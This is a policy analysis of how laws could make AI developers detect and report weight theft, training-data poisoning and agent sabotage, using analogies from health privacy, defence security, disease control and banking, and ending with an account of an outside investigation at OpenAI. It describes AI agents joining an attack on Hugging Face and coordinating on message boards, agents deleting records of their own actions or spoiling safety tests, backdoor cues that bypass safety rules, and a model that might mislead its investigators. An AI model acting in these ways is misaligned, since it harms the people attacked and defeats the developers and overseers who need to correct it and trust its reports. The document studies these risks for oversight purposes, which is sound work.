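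The structure of the discount explains part of the pattern. If the gravity component is a share *x* of the fine and the chance of detection is *p*, a company that discloses pays 1 − *x* of the fine, while one that keeps quiet expects to pay *p* of it, so disclosure is cheaper when *x* > 1 − *p*. GTE's gravity component was $2.38 million and its savings were only $52,264, so *x* was about 98%, and disclosure was cheaper even if the chance of detection was little more than 2%. A factory that had saved a lot of money by not installing a filter might have an *x* of 50%, and would save money by disclosing only if the EPA was more likely than not to catch it.

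The policy also excluded violations that had caused, or might cause, serious harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico offer further explanations. Paperwork errors may be cheaper to find than emissions, a company that discloses an emission may face a private lawsuit, and some companies may have disclosed small violations to draw attention away from large ones.

The policy may still have led companies to search more. The data cover only what companies disclosed, and nobody knows how many audits they carried out. A company might have audited itself, repaired a serious leak and told nobody, which would be a good result that never appeared in the EPA's files.

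Other research leaves the question open. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 violators that did not. Users were more likely to be large companies, and they tended to disclose reporting violations. The study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy, although separate research by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that they did. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short also found that companies that commit to policing themselves comply better only under certain conditions. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* notes that the EPA's only formal evaluation of the policy was a voluntary survey of a few companies that had used it. Most of them liked the policy, but the survey did not analyse why they had looked for violations.

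There is good evidence that leniency brings in reports and that many of them are trivial, but only weak evidence on whether it makes companies search harder for serious problems. A regulator that offered AI developers similar leniency should therefore not treat a large number of disclosures as a sign of success. A developer could report hundreds of files opened without the right form and never check whether anyone had copied its model weights.

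### What would make AI developers look?

Immunity for prompt reports lowers *R*, so it makes both reporting and searching more attractive. For the example company, it works if it brings *R* below $2 million. But a state can waive only the penalties it controls, and those may be a small part of the total. Amir, Levi and Livne measured share-price falls of 0.7% for a disclosed cyberattack and 3.6% for one that was withheld and later exposed, which give a rough idea of the rest. On those figures, silence is better for shareholders if the chance of exposure is below about 19% (0.7/3.6). The withheld attacks were probably more serious, so the comparison is rough. A confidential report to a state office should also cost less than a public announcement, which supports the confidentiality that the American laws already provide.

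Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate some reports, so that the government can learn from them without punishing a company for looking for problems. That would suit near misses and minor misbehaviour by AI agents, but not a theft of model weights, because the authorities can't help trace a stolen model if they don't know whose it is.

Immunity should also cover only the penalties for what a company finds and reports. If it extended to compensation for the people the company harmed, they would bear their own losses to give the company a reason to look, and the company would have less reason to prevent the harm.

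A minimum duty to search deals with the problem more directly, because it penalises a company for not looking, whether or not anything has happened. SB 53 comes close, but it holds large developers to promises they write themselves, so a cautious lawyer will advise them to promise little. Arnold and Llerena identify a similar problem where a company has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment. If the law doesn't set minimum requirements for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a poor one or skip it.

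It is hard to define an adequate search. Arlen and Kraakman observe that courts can judge equipment, such as tape recorders, more easily than human effort. An inspector could easily check that a developer keeps its access logs for a year and runs a monitor over every transcript from its cybersecurity tests. It is harder to check that whoever reads the alerts is paying attention, and inattention was the failure at the federal agency that CISA tested. Still, Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a poorly specified duty will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. A regulator could start with the requirements that are easy to check and add others as it learns.

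Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, a company is treated as knowing whatever reasonable care would have revealed, so the law doesn't need a detailed list. American health-privacy rules already use this doctrine. A hospital must notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach of their records, and discovery is the first day the hospital knew of the breach or would have known by exercising "reasonable diligence". Reasonable diligence means the care expected of a business trying to obey the law in similar circumstances. If SB 53 defined discovery this way, a developer that had a record of a theft but never read it could miss the 15-day deadline.

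The doctrine has a serious limit, however, because it takes effect only after somebody has discovered the event. For the example company, the chance that an event has occurred and a diligent search would have found it is 5%. If there is then a 2% chance that the event comes to light anyway, a $1 million fine gives an expected penalty of

0.05 × 0.02 × $1 million = $1,000.

The company would search only if the expected penalty exceeded $150,000, so the fine would have to exceed $150 million. If the event had a 50% chance of coming to light, a fine of just over $6 million would be enough. Constructive knowledge is therefore useful against harms that usually surface eventually, such as an attack with an identifiable victim, but it does little about a theft that the thief never reveals.

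Courts would also have to decide what diligence requires in a young industry. If no developer reads more than a sample of its transcripts, a developer that reads a sample can argue that it was as diligent as its competitors. The standard might then stay low until a regulator or a court raised it.

Larger penalties for concealment are the most obvious remedy, but they are also the most likely to backfire if used alone, because they can stop the example company from searching at all. They become more useful once companies have to search and keep records, because the records make concealment easier to expose. If the records raised the chance of exposure from 2% to 25%, the penalty needed to make it worthwhile to file a report that costs $5 million would fall from $250 million to $20 million. A legislature that wants both a duty to search and larger penalties should therefore introduce the duty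 before the penalties, or at least at the same time.

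## When should the law presume that an incident has happened?

Even a developer that searches diligently may be unable to tell what happened. Suppose its security team discovers that an outsider controlled an engineer's account for three weeks. The account had access to the model weights, and the access logs for those weeks are missing. The outsider may have copied the weights or only read the engineer's email. If the law requires reports only of known thefts, the developer can truthfully say it knows of none. A test like New York's "reasonable belief" might cover this case, but lawyers could argue that a gap in the logs doesn't make theft likely.

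Under a presumption rule, once somebody establishes specified facts, the law would treat the incident as having happened unless the developer shows otherwise. Any remaining doubt would count against the developer, which controls the records. American health privacy law, the rules for defence contractors and international disease control have all used something similar.

### Health records

Regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) require American hospitals and insurers to notify patients of a "breach" of their records. Under the definition in eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, an event "is presumed to be a breach" if somebody obtains, opens, uses or discloses a record in a way the privacy rules don't permit. The presumption applies unless the organisation "demonstrates that there is a low probability" that the information has been compromised.

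To do that, it must assess at least four things: how sensitive the information is and how easily it identifies patients, who received it, whether anyone acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. The definition also excludes some innocent mistakes, such as when a nurse opens the wrong file in good faith and doesn't go on to use or share the information.

This wording dates from January 2013. According to Healthcare Compliance Pros, a company that sells compliance services, the health department explained that some organisations had set a much higher threshold for a breach than the department intended. AI developers could likewise set the threshold too high for any reporting trigger that depends on their own judgement.

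In 2016 the department applied the presumption to ransomware. HHS's *FACT SHEET* says that an attacker who encrypts patients' records has taken control of them, which counts as acquiring them. The hospital must therefore notify its patients unless it can show a low probability of compromise. It could do this by identifying the exact malware, working out what it does, and checking for attempts to send data to the attacker's servers. The hospital has the burden of proof and must keep documents that support its conclusion. A hospital without traffic records would find it difficult to meet that burden, so the rule gives hospitals a reason to keep them. A legal commentary on JD Supra suggested that the department would probably be sceptical of hospitals that claimed a low probability of compromise.

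Records that the hospital had encrypted to the department's standard are exempt, but only if the encryption still protected them when the attacker gained access. In HHS's example, the hospital need not notify anyone if a thief steals a switched-off laptop with an encrypted disk. But if an employee is logged in and clicks on a malicious link, the laptop decrypts files for the malware just as it does for the employee, and the presumption applies. Model weights raise the same problem, because a server normally has to decrypt them to run the model.

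The presumption applies only after someone notices the improper access, so a hospital that never detects an intruder has nothing to assess. It is also hard to measure how much the 2013 wording increased reporting, because attacks increased too. The fact sheet cites a government estimate of 4,000 ransomware attacks a day in early 2016, four times the 2015 figure.

### Missing secrets

Defence contractors hold classified government documents. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (1995) stated that classified material a contractor could not find within a reasonable time "shall be presumed to be lost until an investigation determines otherwise". The presumption applied because the material was missing and did not require evidence of theft.

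The current regulation no longer contains that sentence. Under eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, a contractor that learns of a security violation must immediately start an inquiry into the "presumed loss, compromise, or suspected compromise". The threshold for reporting is still low, because the contractor must promptly report if the inquiry confirms any of these, even a suspected compromise. The final report must give specific reasons for concluding that a loss or compromise did or did not occur.

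Under the Department of the Air Force's *National Industrial Security Program* (2026), which reprints the Defense Department's procedures, the government's security agency makes the final decision on whether a loss or compromise occurred. It first reviews the contractor's final report and investigates further if necessary. By contrast, OpenAI alone decided that the intruder who entered its staff forum in 2023 was probably a private individual.

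People can notice that a document is missing only if they know it should be there. eCFR's *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information* therefore requires contractors to keep access records for Top Secret material, obtain receipts when it moves, and take an inventory every year. Two authorised people must destroy it, and the contractor must keep the destruction record for two years. Nuclear operators keep similar accounts of their material. According to the Department of the Air Force manual, contractors do not have to keep such accounts of Secret or Confidential information. A missing Secret document may therefore go unnoticed, in which case a presumption of loss can't help.

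Inventories find a lot of missing material, but little of it may have been stolen. *Classified Records Said to be Missing from National Archives* (Aftergood, 2012) describes a three-year investigation at a government records centre near Washington. An inventory found that 81 boxes containing Top Secret or nuclear weapons information were missing, and investigators could not account for another 1,540 boxes of less sensitive material. An official said there were no signs of theft or espionage. It was reasonable to presume that the boxes were lost, but presuming that spies had taken them would probably have been wrong in nearly every case.

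The 1995 rule can't simply be extended to model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place. The closest equivalent to a missing document is a missing portable drive that held a copy, or a missing record, such as a gap in the access log.

### Diseases reportable from a single case

The World Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)* require countries to report even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The regulations state that a case of any of these "is unusual or unexpected and may have serious public health impact". A country must still establish that the patient has the disease, using the organization's definitions, but it cannot then avoid reporting by arguing that one case is unimportant.

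For other diseases, including cholera and Ebola, officials must assess whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. They must report the event if it meets at least two of these four criteria. Amendments adopted in 2024 require the same assessment for clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause. According to WHO, the amended text has been current since 19 September 2025.

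The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations*, a survey of American health departments, more than 90% of jurisdictions required doctors and laboratories to report suspected and probable cases of the four diseases within 24 hours. The survey did not measure whether they complied. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* covered the offices responsible for reporting to WHO. Of those that responded, 13% had never reported a potential international emergency, and 5% said they had once decided against reporting one. One explanation given was "maybe fear of its impact". The 13% may have had nothing to report, and the 5% could be too low because officials might not admit to withholding a report.

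Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues concluded that more prescriptive criteria and better training could improve reporting (*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, 2012). This gives some support for using a fixed list rather than questions that need judgement.

The rule for weight exfiltration proposed by Gomez and colleagues follows the four-disease list. They argue that reporting before anyone confirms harm is justified if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Weight theft clearly meets the last condition. The likelihood of severe harm is much less certain, because it depends on the model and the thief. But a developer can't recall a stolen copy, so there is a good case for reporting even if the chance of severe harm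 is modest.

| Rule | Triggering facts | What the law presumes | What the reporter can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Improper access to, or use or disclosure of, a patient's unsecured record | The information has been compromised | Prove a low probability of compromise |
| 1995 contractor manual | Nobody can find classified material within a reasonable time | The material is lost | Investigate and show that it is not |
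| International Health Regulations | One case of a listed disease | The case is important enough to report | Dispute the diagnosis, but not the importance |

### What does a year without an alarm prove?

None of these rules presumes an incident when nothing has been noticed. A calculation shows why such a presumption would be unwise and why a year with no detected incidents is weak evidence of safety.

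Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of losing its weights in any year and would detect 40% of thefts. Both figures are invented. Among 1,000 such developers, 50 would suffer a theft, of which 20 would be detected and 30 missed. If there are no false alarms, 980 developers have a quiet year, including the 30 victims. The chance that a developer with a quiet year has lost its weights is therefore

30 / 980 ≈ 3.1%.

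A year without an alarm has lowered the chance of theft only from 5% to 3.1%. The size of the drop depends on how well the developer can detect theft.

| Detection rate | Chance of theft after a quiet year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 40% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.3% |

If a developer does no monitoring, the absence of detected thefts is no evidence that none occurred. Even with some monitoring, the chance of an undetected theft grows over time. If each year is independent and thefts not detected within the first year are never discovered, a developer with a 40% detection rate and no detected thefts in ten years has about a 27% chance of having had its weights stolen at least once.

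About 97% of developers that detect no theft in a given year have had none, so a law that presumed theft whenever none was detected would nearly always be wrong. The figures support testing a developer's detection rate more than they support presuming an incident.

They also show a problem with copying the health rule's wording. HIPAA does not give a figure for "low probability". A developer could point to a year without alarms and argue that 3.1% is low, although the figure is low mostly because of the assumption that theft was unlikely to begin with. A rule for AI should specify the evidence that a developer needs, such as complete traffic records, so that it can't rely on the absence of an alarm.

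### What does an alarm prove?

The opposite mistake is to presume an incident whenever a detector raises an alarm. Suppose a developer's systems record 100,000 unusual transfers in a year, and one of them is a theft. The detector catches 90% of thefts and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It will wrongly flag about 100 of the 99,999 harmless transfers, so the chance that a flagged transfer is the theft is

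0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%.

The detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless transfers, but more than 99% of its alarms are false because harmless transfers are far more common than thefts.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, a system produces a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. A detector that caught all 20 but wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless entries would raise about 10 false alarms a day, so only two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, more than the ability to recognise attacks, limits how useful a detector can be.

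A presumption rule can avoid much of this problem by requiring several facts at once. Suppose logs are missing for 1% of the harmless transfers the detector flags, but for half of the thefts it flags, because thieves often delete logs. Suppose that among the flagged cases with missing logs, an outsider controlled the account in 2% of the harmless transfers and 80% of the thefts. The table shows what happens as the rule requires more facts. The last column uses the earlier 5% yearly chance of theft instead of assuming that a theft is certain.

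| Facts required | Harmless transfers that qualify | Share of thefts that qualify | Chance of theft if one certainly occurred | Chance if a theft was only 5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged transfer | 100 | 90% | 0.9% | 0.045% |
| The same, with missing logs | 1 | 45% | 31% | 2.2% |
| The same, with missing logs and a compromised account | 0.02 | 36% | 95% | 47% |

Requiring all three facts makes the presumption about a thousand times more likely to be right in the last column, but the rule covers only 36% of thefts. The calculation assumes that the facts are unrelated in harmless cases. If a faulty server tends to produce both strange transfers and missing logs, the rule will cause more false presumptions than the table shows.

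At a 47% probability of theft, the presumption would be wrong slightly more often than right. That is acceptable if the only consequence is a short report, but not if it is a fine for losing the weights. A law could therefore use the presumption to decide who must report, but require ordinary proof of the theft before imposing liability.

### Would regulators drown in reports?

Banking is the main cautionary example for rules that make companies report suspicions. American banks must report transactions that they suspect, or have reason to suspect, involve crime. The Treasury's financial crimes office received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, a median of 4% of the reports filed by 19 large banks led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. That figure probably understates how often the reports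 are used, because the group wants lighter reporting duties and investigators can search the reports without contacting a bank. Still, a system in which most reports lead to no inquiry is a poor model for AI.

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts explained how large fines for failing to report can make reports less useful. In his model, a bank has some idea of how suspicious each transaction is, but the government sees only whether the bank filed a report and, sometimes, whether the transaction later proved to be money laundering. The government therefore fines banks for laundering they failed to report. If the fine is very large, a bank protects itself by reporting even transactions it considers almost certainly innocent, and the government can no longer tell which ones the bank actually suspects. In the extreme case, the bank reports every transaction, which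 is no more useful than reporting none.

A larger fine gives a bank reason to report transactions that are less likely to be laundering. Suppose a report costs the bank $100 and the government would discover 10% of unreported laundering. If the fine is $1 million, the bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 0.1% chance of being laundering, since 0.001 × 0.1 × $1 million = $100. If the fine is $100 million, it reports anything above 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000. Takáts found American evidence consistent with his model, and suggested lower fines and a fee for each report.

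An AI reporting law could have the same problem if it combined a vague duty to report suspicions with a large penalty for not reporting. Ten developers with the detector described earlier would send about 1,000 reports a year if every flagged transfer required one, and nearly all would be false alarms. If a report were required only when logs were also missing, they would send about ten a year, and if the account also had to be compromised, about one every two or three years. Even if the invented rates were wrong by a factor of 50, a state office could read every report.

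Fixed trigger facts also weaken the incentive to over-report that Takáts identified. A bank reports too much partly because a court may later disagree with its judgement of what was suspicious. A developer with complete logs and no compromised account can show that the rule didn't apply, so it gains little by reporting just in case. Disease control provides some evidence that specific triggers don't necessarily lead to excessive reporting. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* counted only 24 U.S. events posted on WHO's secure website by December 2011, half of them associated with influenza. However, national officials assessed events before reporting them, and the United States faced no fines for failing to report.

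The first notice could be short, giving only the model's name, the dates, the compromised account's level of access and the missing records. Keeping it confidential would reduce the damage to the developer's reputation if no theft had happened, and would avoid telling other attackers about the weakness. The developer could then investigate and try to rebut the presumption. The Department of the Air Force gives contractors on its bases 20 working days to submit a final report, and allows extensions. A similar period would probably be enough for a developer with good records.

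If a regulator published yearly totals, it would need to separate presumed, confirmed and rebutted incidents. Otherwise a large number of presumed thefts could make AI developers look much less secure than they are. Developers might also leave harmless cases unresolved because a rebuttal takes time. A deadline for the final report would help, and so would a rule that the regulator, not the developer, decides when to close a case.

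A more serious objection is that a presumption, like any duty to report, gives developers a reason not to look for the facts that trigger it. Outsiders can sometimes establish those facts. They alerted the victim in about a third of Mandiant's cases, and the police or a cloud provider could send the same warning to the regulator. An inspector can also find missing logs more easily than a theft. But some duty to search would still be necessary, because a presumption applies only after somebody has found the facts.

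### What might the rules for AI look like?

The rules below are illustrations, not text from any law or bill. Each relies on facts that a developer or inspector could check, and leads only to a confidential report.

| Harm | Triggering facts | What the law would presume | What would rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | An unauthorised person controlled an account that could read the weights, and the access or traffic logs for that period are incomplete | Somebody copied the weights | Independent evidence that a full copy could not have left |
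| Training-data poisoning | A cue reliably makes a model bypass a safety rule, and documents from outside the company contain the cue | Somebody planted the documents to cause this | An innocent origin, or a training experiment in which the documents don't cause the behaviour |
| Sabotage by an AI agent | An agent deleted or disabled records of its own actions without instructions, and the developer cannot reconstruct what it did | The agent was hiding something that its developer would want to know | A backup record, or evidence that a software fault caused the deletion |

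### Stolen weights

The rule on weights is the most promising, because good security makes its presumption easy to rebut. Suppose an intruder controlled an account for 30 days, and the access logs are missing. If the server enforced the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour that RAND discussed, no more than 288 megabytes could have left, which is less than 0.03% of a 1-terabyte model. The developer could send the regulator the records of the limit and close the case quickly. With no such limit, the whole model could have left within minutes, and the developer would struggle to rebut the presumption without its logs.

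The rule would therefore give developers a reason to install limits and store logs where an intruder can't delete them. Suppose a developer expects one compromised account every two years, and an unrebutted presumption costs it $1 million in investigations and lost business. Deleting its logs would then cost it an average of $500,000 a year, probably more than storing them would. The rule would also cover intrusions that last longer than the company keeps its logs. A developer in that position can currently say that it has no evidence of theft, but the rule would require it to report the possibility.

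An exemption for encrypted weights would need the same limit as the one for hospital laptops. It should not apply if the intruder also took the key or if the compromised account could load the weights in readable form.

The rule fails if nobody discovers the compromised account. It also misses an authorised employee who copies the weights to a portable drive, because no outsider controlled the account. A legislature could add a second trigger, as in the 1995 manual, for a missing drive that had held the weights, but this would work only if the developer kept an inventory of such drives. Presuming theft whenever someone with access leaves for a competitor and the logs are incomplete would cover employees more broadly, but it would probably be a mistake. AI researchers change jobs often, so the presumption would cast suspicion on many people who had done nothing wrong.

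### Poisoned training data

The poisoning rule presumes intent. A developer can test whether documents cause a behaviour, but it usually can't find out why somebody posted them. The presumption would let it send a warning without settling that question, and one case could be enough for a warning, as it is for smallpox. The warning could include the documents' web addresses and the cue, so that the regulator could alert other developers who might have collected the same pages.

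Some cues have innocent explanations. If thousands of web pages contain the same legal notice followed by the same paragraph, a model may learn to produce the paragraph whenever it sees the notice. The rule avoids most such cases by covering only behaviour that bypasses a safety rule, such as helping with a weapon when the model would normally refuse. If someone posted the documents as part of a legitimate security experiment, the developer could rebut the presumption of intent by identifying the researchers. Other developers would still need the warning, so the rebuttal should not cancel it.

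However, the rule depends on finding a backdoor, and an auditor may fail to find one even with full access to the model. Presuming poisoning whenever a developer can't establish where its data came from wouldn't require finding a backdoor, but it would be far too broad, because training sets contain huge numbers of web pages by unknown writers. The backdoor rule also wouldn't cover the Pravda network, whose articles spread false claims without needing a secret cue.

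### Why presumption works badly for sabotage

Faulty work is a poor reason to presume sabotage. In the earlier example of an agent that wrote 100,000 safety tests, presuming sabotage from each faulty test would be wrong more than 95% of the time and would require the developer to send about 2,100 reports for that one agent.

Patterns in AI agents' mistakes can help detect sabotage, but they are not strong enough evidence for the law to presume it. A developer might check whether its agents make more mistakes in work that affects their own release than in similar work that doesn't. If it made 500 such comparisons a year, each with a 1% chance of producing a misleading pattern, it would expect five misleading patterns even if no agent had sabotaged anything. Real sabotage might be rarer than that, in which case most of the patterns it found would be misleading.

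It is also unclear what would rebut the presumption. A missing document may turn up in another cabinet, and traffic records can show that no large file left a building, but a developer can't produce equally good evidence that an agent had no harmful purpose. Neither innocent-looking reasoning nor a clean repeat test would prove it. The outcome would depend mainly on the regulator's standard of proof, and hardly at all on what the agent had done, because nearly every presumption would stand if the regulator demanded proof and fall if it accepted a clean test.

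The illustrative rule in the table therefore covers only deleted or disabled records. This is much narrower than sabotage, so an agent that leaves its records intact but writes a subtly useless safety test would not trigger the rule. The developer can often rebut the presumption by finding a backup. But an agent may delete files because they fill a disk or because it misunderstands its task, so even this presumption should lead only to an investigation.

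For the rest, a duty to report possible sabotage may work better than a presumption. Defence contractors already have such a duty under § 117.8 (eCFR), which requires them to send the Federal Bureau of Investigation a prompt written report of any "actual, probable, or possible" sabotage they learn of at any of their sites. The contractor doesn't have to decide whether the sabotage happened, and the law doesn't presume that it did. The drafters presumably had human saboteurs in mind, but a legislature could write a similar duty for AI agents. It would still need a threshold for reporting, since any bug could be sabotage.

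Gomez and colleagues suggest one way to set a threshold for a different problem, the harms that chatbots may cause continuously across large populations. Financial firms compare their fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer could similarly record how often an agent spoils safety tests and report an abnormal rise without claiming to know the cause. This would catch an agent that sabotaged many tests. But an agent that deliberately spoiled one test in 1,000 would raise the share of spoiled tests only from about 2.0% to 2.1%, and an ordinary software update could easily do the same.

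## What can compulsory audits find that incident reports miss?

Reporting duties and presumption rules take effect only after somebody has found a possible problem. A compulsory audit brings in an outsider to look for problems, whether or not the developer suspects any. But people use "audit" for four different activities, one of which need not involve looking for incidents.

In a paperwork check, the auditor compares a company's written procedures with the law and asks for proof that staff follow them. In a records search, the auditor goes through logs, transcripts and code for signs of past incidents. A planted test, such as a fake theft, checks whether staff notice it. An on-site investigation usually starts from a known or suspected incident. Investigators interview staff and request more data as they learn what happened.

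| Activity | Stolen weights | Poisoned training data | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork check | Missing logs or skipped reviews, but not the theft | Weak checks on data sources | Weak review of agents' work |
| Records search | The theft, if logs of the transfer survive | Planted documents, if the auditor already suspects a cue or a source | Written plans and repeated faults, but rarely one subtle fault |
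| Planted test | The share of thefts that staff would miss | The share of planted documents that filters would miss | The share of spoiled work that reviewers would miss |
| On-site investigation | How the thief got in and what left | Which documents caused a known behaviour | The best chance of establishing intent |

These entries are judgements, and they assume good access. (In the study of a model with a hidden objective, only the teams with its weights and training data found it.)

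### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. SB 315, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days to comply. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit requirement as a possible shift in AI regulation from disclosure to verification, and compares it with the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires.

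The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section covers the developer's safety framework, its transparency reports, its summaries of risks from internal use and the accuracy of its public statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, so the audit doesn't cover it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit more broadly than the statute does, as a check on compliance with the Act generally.

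Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer follow a federal law instead only if that law requires independent audits of, among other things, "critical safety incident reporting". Oddly, this is stricter than what SB 315 itself requires.

The audit could still help with detection. If a developer promised in its framework to review its access logs every week, an auditor could discover that it never had. But the auditor doesn't have to search those logs for a theft, and a developer that promised very little could pass easily.

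Suppose the auditor finds a theft that the developer missed. Section 10 does not require the auditor to tell the state, and the developer may have bound the auditor to confidentiality. Once the auditor tells the developer, the 72-hour reporting clock could start, but only if there is reason to believe that the theft led to a death or injury. Otherwise, the state might learn about the theft only from the audit report, and only if the auditor treated it as a material departure from the framework.

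The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess internal controls and explain the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

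Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The drafters may still have expected the state to obtain some unredacted reports, since they exempted any it holds from public records requests.

### What New York dropped and Congress is considering

New York considered a stronger audit, with two features that Illinois lacks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March of that year, required an annual audit of compliance with the section that contained the duty to report safety incidents, and let the attorney general see the unredacted report on request.

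The amended bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, also published by the New York State Senate, no longer contained the audit clause. Governor Hochul signed the later amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), so those amendments did not remove the clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) also attributes the removal to an earlier amendment. It adds that California's AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits, though California's law doesn't require them either.

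The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could comply by describing a very modest arrangement.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. American nuclear plants have similar resident inspectors, who work for the regulator. An evaluator in the building could examine an incident while the records were fresh, and would not depend on the company for future contracts. But evaluators who work beside the same people for years can become too trusting, so the government would probably need to rotate them. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

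DLA Piper also describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would license audit bodies, and a Virginia measure, SB 384, that orders a study. Arnold and Llerena suggest using third-party auditors to establish the facts after incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, and giving authorities investigative powers for when they learn only afterwards what to ask. Their proposals would mostly help explain incidents that somebody had already noticed. However, they also want to find out whether the developer had seen similar incidents before, which could reveal hidden ones.

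### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

SB 315 bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will probably want to be hired again the following year.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested how much this matters. Gujarat required certain polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. Factories in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central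 pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

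The trial is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can determine what an audit finds. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much random assignment, the checks and the pay each contributed to the improvement. Rechecking an audit would also be harder in AI. A technician can measure a chimney again the next week, but a second auditor looking for signs of stolen model weights would have to search the same logs and might make the same mistakes.

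Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat system. Morrison Foerster notes that large developers must already pay a share of the state agency's administrative costs, so the state will have a way to collect money from them. If an audit cost $2 million, the smallest company covered would pay at most 0.4% of its revenue. The state could then assign the auditors itself. With the developer's help, it could also check their work by placing a few fake incidents in the records and seeing whether the auditors found them.

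The main obstacle may be a lack of qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start date gives the field roughly a year and a half to build this expertise.

### Six days at OpenAI

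After the attack on Hugging Face, two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. This voluntary investigation gave outsiders one of their closest looks at an incident inside a frontier developer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out its terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

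An audit that is thorough within its scope can still miss a related incident if nobody asks about it. OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how OpenAI had handled its own investigation or whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The agents' posts on the German wiki, which were not yet public, would have been evidence of one.

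The investigators accepted no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data, and they used about $400,000 worth. They had little choice, given the amount of data, but Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that it misled them.

Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved. They had to ask OpenAI for data, and it supplied more several times. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI said it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. Wijk and colleagues say that each return visit substantially deepened their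 understanding, so a two-day audit would have been much less useful.

An outsider who can't search a company's systems needs some way to tell whether the company has left anything out. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had small gaps. A sample of 100 can support a claim like that. If only 97% of messages had a matching agent, the chance of matching all 100 would be

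0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%,

so 100 matches out of 100 would be good evidence that the true share was at least 97%. But this check could reveal only missing transcripts from that board. It could not reveal another message board that OpenAI had never mentioned.

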